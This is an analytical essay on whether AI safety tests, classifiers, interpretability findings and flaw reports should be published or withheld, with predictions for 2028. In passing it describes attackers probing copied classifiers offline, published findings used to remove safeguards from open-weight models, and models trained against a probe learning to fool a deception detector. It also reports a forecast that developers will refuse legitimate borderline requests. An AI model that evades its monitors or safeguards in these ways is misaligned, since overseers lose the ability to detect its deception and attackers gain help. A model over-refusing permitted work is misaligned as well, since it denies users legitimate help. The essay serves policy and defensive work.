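These differences lead to separate predictions for the end of 2028. "The three companies" are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Material | Prediction | What would refute it |
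|---|---|---|
| Test software | AISI and Anthropic still give everyone the current versions of Inspect and Petri, or of their successors | Either restricts new versions and cites misuse |
| Ordinary questions | Of the benchmarks launched in 2027 and 2028 that the three companies report for their main models, most keep at least half their questions private | Most publish all their questions and answers at launch |
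| Questions with hazardous biology | Makers of expert-level virology tests share them only with people they have checked | A major developer, government institute or established non-profit posts a full set with answers |
| Raw outputs | At most one of the three companies routinely publishes complete transcripts of its alignment tests | Two or more do |
| Conclusions | All three companies publish safety results for every main model they release, even if they redact parts | Any of them releases a main model to the public without such results |

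The prediction about ordinary questions assumes that good ones stay hard to produce. If AI makes expert-level questions easy to write and check, evaluators could publish each set soon after using it and move on to the next. The delay between a test's first use and its full release should then shrink, even as models get better at memorising what they read. If the delay stays the same or grows even though new questions have become easy to produce, then having an easy fix does less to keep a field open than the history of software suggests.

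## Sharing AI safety tools and interpretability findings

Publishing a test can spoil it, but most other safety tools get better as more people use them. Misuse classifiers read the requests people send to a model, and often its answers, and block the dangerous ones. Automated testing tools such as Petri use one model to probe another for bad behaviour. Tracing software follows a model's calculations to show which parts of the model produced a particular answer.

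Researchers also publish findings about how models represent concepts. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number often helps represent several unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activations that match one concept, then alter a pattern to check whether the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this work and ask whether it makes models safer. They list malicious exploitation and false confidence in partial or wrong explanations among the risks of the research.

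### What developers gave away and what they kept

The largest developers have released many of these tools free of charge.

| Release | What anyone can use | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (Anthropic, early 2025) | A paper on the method and its results | The trained classifiers that guard Claude |
| Circuit-tracing library (Anthropic, May 2025) | Software for tracing open-weight models | The internals of Claude |
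| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, October 2025) | Two trained classifiers, which businesses may modify and use | The safeguards on OpenAI's own products |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2025) | Trained tools for examining the open-weight Gemma 3 models | The internals of Gemini |

Anthropic also released two automated testing tools in full, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December 2025. Bloom writes tests for any behaviour the user describes.

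These companies released tools that work on models anyone can download, and withheld whatever would expose their own best models. Fear of rivals could explain most of what they withheld, but fear of misuse is a good explanation for withholding the classifiers. An attacker with a copy of a classifier can try thousands of phrasings against it in private. The same attempts against Claude go through Anthropic's servers, where the company can notice them and close the account. OpenAI's downloadable classifiers lack that protection, although each business that uses them writes its own policy for them to apply, which an attacker may not know.

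Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a research platform called Silico for its own use and now sells it for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. A price that high is more likely to exclude students than criminals.

Academic researchers mostly publish their code without discussing misuse. A standard conference checklist includes a question about whether they have put safeguards on any data or models with a high risk of misuse. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which releases code for finding concepts inside models, marks the question as not applicable. So does *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), on the grounds that interpretability work poses no such risks. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), however, says in its discussion of social effects that insight into a model's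 internals "may enable malicious manipulation". Three papers are too few to show what the field believes. The checklist question also covers only data and models, so a researcher can answer it honestly without considering whether a finding would help an attacker.

### Two groups that withheld by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked on the theory of keeping advanced AI under control, went much further. Its *2018 Update* announced that it would keep most new results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them.

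MIRI couldn't predict which of its ideas would help people build more powerful AI. Some might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and so makes a calculation more trustworthy but never faster. Publishing ideas like that would be harmless. Others might be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but which people used to develop the systems that can. Ideas of that kind might take five or ten years to become dangerous. MIRI's researchers also said they thought more freely in closed meetings, because they didn't have to judge whether an idea was safe before mentioning it to a colleague.

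MIRI said it chose secrecy partly because of the danger, but also because writing papers took time away from research and its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. It admitted that secrecy would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems.

In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The secrecy around the work may have had little to do with that, since the idea was speculative from the start. But secrecy gave outsiders less chance to spot a mistake early, and makes it hard for them to work out now what went wrong.

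By 2024, MIRI had concluded that alignment research was progressing far too slowly, and had shifted its focus to warning policymakers and the public (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty, initially between the United States and China, under which an international body could monitor or ban research that moves general-purpose AI towards superintelligence. Governments could not carry out banned research, share it or allow it on their territory. MIRI cites, as one precedent, the secrecy that American law imposes on nuclear weapons information. MIRI, which had earlier restricted its own publications, is now asking governments to restrict everyone's. Interpretability research would stay legal under the draft unless it also advanced general capabilities or helped people evade the treaty's checks.

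Conjecture, a London company, adopted a secrecy policy called the *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had copied GPT-2 as a student. The policy divides projects into secret, private and public ones. Named individuals may know about a secret project, and named groups may know about a private one. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AI as generally capable as people. Even revealing Conjecture's interest in a published technique could count as a leak, because it might draw attention to the technique. Gidney later objected on similar grounds to Google's announcement of its quantum circuits.

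Making a project secret was easier than making it public. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. A private project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including a senior manager, would lose their job.

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026. Like MIRI, he has turned to politics, and he is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

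### Whether findings help rivals and attackers

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan opened a wider debate with a forum post, *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The case for withholding a finding rests on four premises:

1. The finding could make models more capable or their safeguards weaker.
2. Other people would not soon find it themselves.
3. Withholding it is feasible.
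4. Safety research would lose less than the public would gain.

Part of the worry in 2023 was about H3, a new language model design whose developers had drawn on interpretability research into induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which discusses H3, replied that no advance credited to interpretability had yet contributed to the strongest models. But the commenter warned that this was weak reassurance, because few advances of any kind last and a single one could matter a great deal.

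*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, credits studies of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Attention is the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier word. The post counts informal analysis and trial and error as interpretability work, so the two accounts differ partly in how they define the term.

The premise has become more plausible since then, because companies now use interpretability to train models. In February 2026 Goodfire published a method for reducing hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* explains that the method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect likely hallucinations. The probe's outputs then serve as rewards in further training. Fewer hallucinations would make a model both safer and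 a better product.

Training against a probe could spoil it, much as training on test questions spoils a test. The model might learn to fool the probe while still making things up. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes the fear that developers would ruin their best means of checking for deception, but argues that there is no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid training on internals. Goodfire's founders say the technique probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet. If they are right to be cautious, publishing a lie detector is risky even if no criminal reads the paper, because a well-meaning developer may train against it.

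People have also used published interpretability findings to remove safeguards from open-weight models, so the premise is hard to reject outright. But the extra harm may be small, because most of those safeguards were already weak, as Anthropic found with GLM-5.3. The strongest safeguards are mostly on hosted models, which run on the developer's servers, where outsiders can't alter the internals.

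Several people in the 2023 debate thought the danger would grow as the field succeeded. One commenter said that nobody could separate the knowledge needed to control a network from the knowledge needed to improve it, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into one part for reactors and another for bombs. On this view, interpretability had been harmless mainly because it didn't yet work very well, so its past record would be a poor guide to how safe it is to publish later findings.

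### Whether others would find them anyway

Attackers may well be able to reproduce an interpretability finding on their own, which they can't do with the wording of a private test. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it. Barez and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that separately trained models develop similar internal representations. If that is broadly true, researchers studying different models will often make the same discovery, and a finding from a closed model may also hold for an open one.

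Discovery is getting easier too. The Cognitive Revolution describes Silico as a research agent, so customers are paying for software that does some of the investigation. The tools Google trained for Gemma 3 save other researchers the expense of training their own.

Some findings may be harder to reproduce. Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations down into simpler patterns, can find different patterns when retrained from a different random start. Only a developer's own staff can examine a closed model directly, so a discovery that depends on its particular internals could stay secret for much longer.

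Nobody seems to have measured how often two groups make the same interpretability finding, or how much time passes between the two discoveries. Researchers could estimate both from the dates of overlapping papers, as Herr and colleagues did with bug reports. Until somebody does, a researcher who withholds a finding about an open-weight model should probably assume that others could make it within months. That timescale is a guess based on how accessible the models are.

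### Whether secrets would hold

Conjecture's policy includes a calculation of how easily secrets leak. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. Conjecture therefore limited each secret to the people who needed it. It relied mainly on reputation to deter leaks, and thought this would work because so few people were doing alignment research.

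Nate Soares of MIRI told Hobbhahn and Chan that, if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community that shared its findings freely among members but with no one else. By Conjecture's arithmetic, a community of 300 would have only a 5% chance of keeping its secrets even if each member were 99% reliable. This assumes that members act independently and that any leak reveals everything. In practice, a leaked hint may be useless, and a secret may only have to last a few months. Still, the field has already outgrown the conditions Conjecture relied on. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors from universities, companies and non-profits in several countries.

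Hobbhahn and Chan suggested a milder approach: researchers would first show the riskiest findings to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. They thought a basic insight into how networks compute was riskier than a probe, and another example of a known mechanism carried very little risk. This is easier to run than a closed community, but somebody has to predict a finding's uses, which MIRI had considered nearly impossible.

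Researchers can also choose different projects. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in the 2023 debate that researchers should usually avoid projects whose results would do harm if published. He thought worrying about indirect effects was paralysing, and he wanted a large, open field. His team has since released Gemma Scope 2, which is consistent with that view.

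### What safety research would lose

Far more people work on making AI more capable than on understanding it. A commenter in the 2023 debate saw this as a strong reason to publish, because a useful finding could help interpretability a lot while barely affecting the rest of AI research. Another argued that tools improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them, so secrecy would especially harm interpretability software. The second commenter would have accepted AI arriving six months sooner in return for good tools that every developer used.

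Open publication also lets researchers correct each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that couldn't be compared. If one of the first two groups had kept its result private, the other's conclusion might have gone unchallenged. A mistake in interpretability research could lead a developer to trust a model it shouldn't trust.

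The best reply is that a few findings will probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that five harmless publications are little evidence of whether a major one would be safe. That is a reason to review exceptional results carefully, but not to withhold everything by default.

All four premises are most plausible for a finding that only a developer's staff could make and that has one specific dangerous use. An example is the details of how a safeguard reads a closed model's activations. Few people need these details, an attacker would want them, and outsiders could still study the general method. Findings about open-weight models are much more common. Others can probably repeat that work and many safety researchers can use it, so at least two of the premises look weak for those findings.

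### Reporting flaws in AI models

A person who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model often has no obvious place to report it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) say that many researchers don't report flaws at all, and that others tell just one developer even though models from several companies have the same problem. The piece summarises a proposal they made with 32 co-authors.

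One proposal is a standard flaw report modelled on those used in software security. It would name the system and the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and identify the policy it breaks. For bad outputs, it would also state how often they appear, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that gets past the safeguards 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries, so a flaw that looks rare in a quick check may still be easy to exploit.

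A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including model developers, sites that host the models and companies that build products on them. It would tell the public after a delay, which could be longer for sensitive flaws. This would do for AI roughly what CERT has done for software. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that the existing collections of reports are fragmented. For example, one database gathers public reports of harm, and another takes users' reports of vulnerabilities.

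Some developers pay people to report ways around their models' safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by its new classifiers, and paid four people a total of $55,000 for getting through every level. That July, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single method that made its ChatGPT agent answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

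It makes sense to keep a working method for getting dangerous biological advice from a model confidential. But a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be free to warn other companies whose models have the same flaw, or to tell the public if the developer never fixes it. In software, researchers usually deal with the second problem by setting a deadline after which they can publish. Longpre and Appel also want rewards to cover more kinds of flaw, because many existing programmes pay only for security bugs and not for faults such as harmful mental health advice.

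Testers can face legal risk even if they haven't signed an agreement. A developer's terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of either ban could cover ordinary safety research. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would make this protection conditional on responsible disclosure and on not misusing sensitive information. It adds that developers can already make this promise by contract, without waiting for a law, and can include a commitment not to retaliate against critics.

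Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills in seven American states. Four of the bills have become law. They regulate large developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none protects people who use a leading model for authorised security testing of other systems. Disclose.io predicts that developers with a legal duty to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks will refuse more borderline requests, including legitimate ones, though it acknowledges that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills were drafted.

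### Models that developers can fix and models they can't recall

Private reporting works very well for hosted models because the developer can add a filter or retrain the model, and every user gets the change at once. Suppose a fix takes 14 days and attackers would independently find half of such flaws within 90 days. Under the same simple model of exposure used for software, attackers could use a flaw for about 17 hours on average during a 14-day embargo. The developer can also check its records for anyone who has already used the flaw.

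The developer of an open-weight model can fix a flaw in the next version, but people will still have copies of the old one. How much this matters depends on who is harmed by the flaw. If it lets a malicious web page hijack an AI agent, the business running the agent will probably install the update to protect itself. If it lets someone get help with a weapon, the attacker is the one who would have to install the update, so keeping the flaw secret only delays its misuse.

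Private reporting before release is especially valuable for open-weight models because the developer can't fix every copy afterward. Once a model is released, publishing the full details of a misuse flaw gives attackers a method, and defenders can do little except improve the next model or guard against the resulting attacks. A general warning can still help people decide whether to use the model.

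*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how well models resist attempts to get past their safeguards, rejects complete openness as a default. It recommends publishing overall scores, broad types of attack and harmless examples, and weighing how severe a flaw is, whether it works on other models and whether anyone can patch it. It also distinguishes documenting a weakness from making it substantially easier to exploit. Its stated reason for restriction is the effort an attacker would save, so it fits better than most interpretability publishing with the claim that easier exploitation leads to restriction.

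If that difference persists, developers will continue to share tools for studying models while keeping their safeguards private. In 2027 and 2028, at least two of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will probably release new software for examining the internals of open-weight models, free for anyone to use. None of the three is likely to release the trained classifiers that protect its best hosted model against biological misuse.

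Interpretability findings will probably also stay mostly open. Of 200 randomly chosen interpretability papers from the 2028 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, fewer than ten should mention leaving out a method, result or piece of code for fear of misuse. Ten or more would refute the prediction. The count would miss papers that researchers never submitted and omissions they didn't mention. NeurIPS could catch some of these omissions by asking on its checklist what researchers withheld and why.
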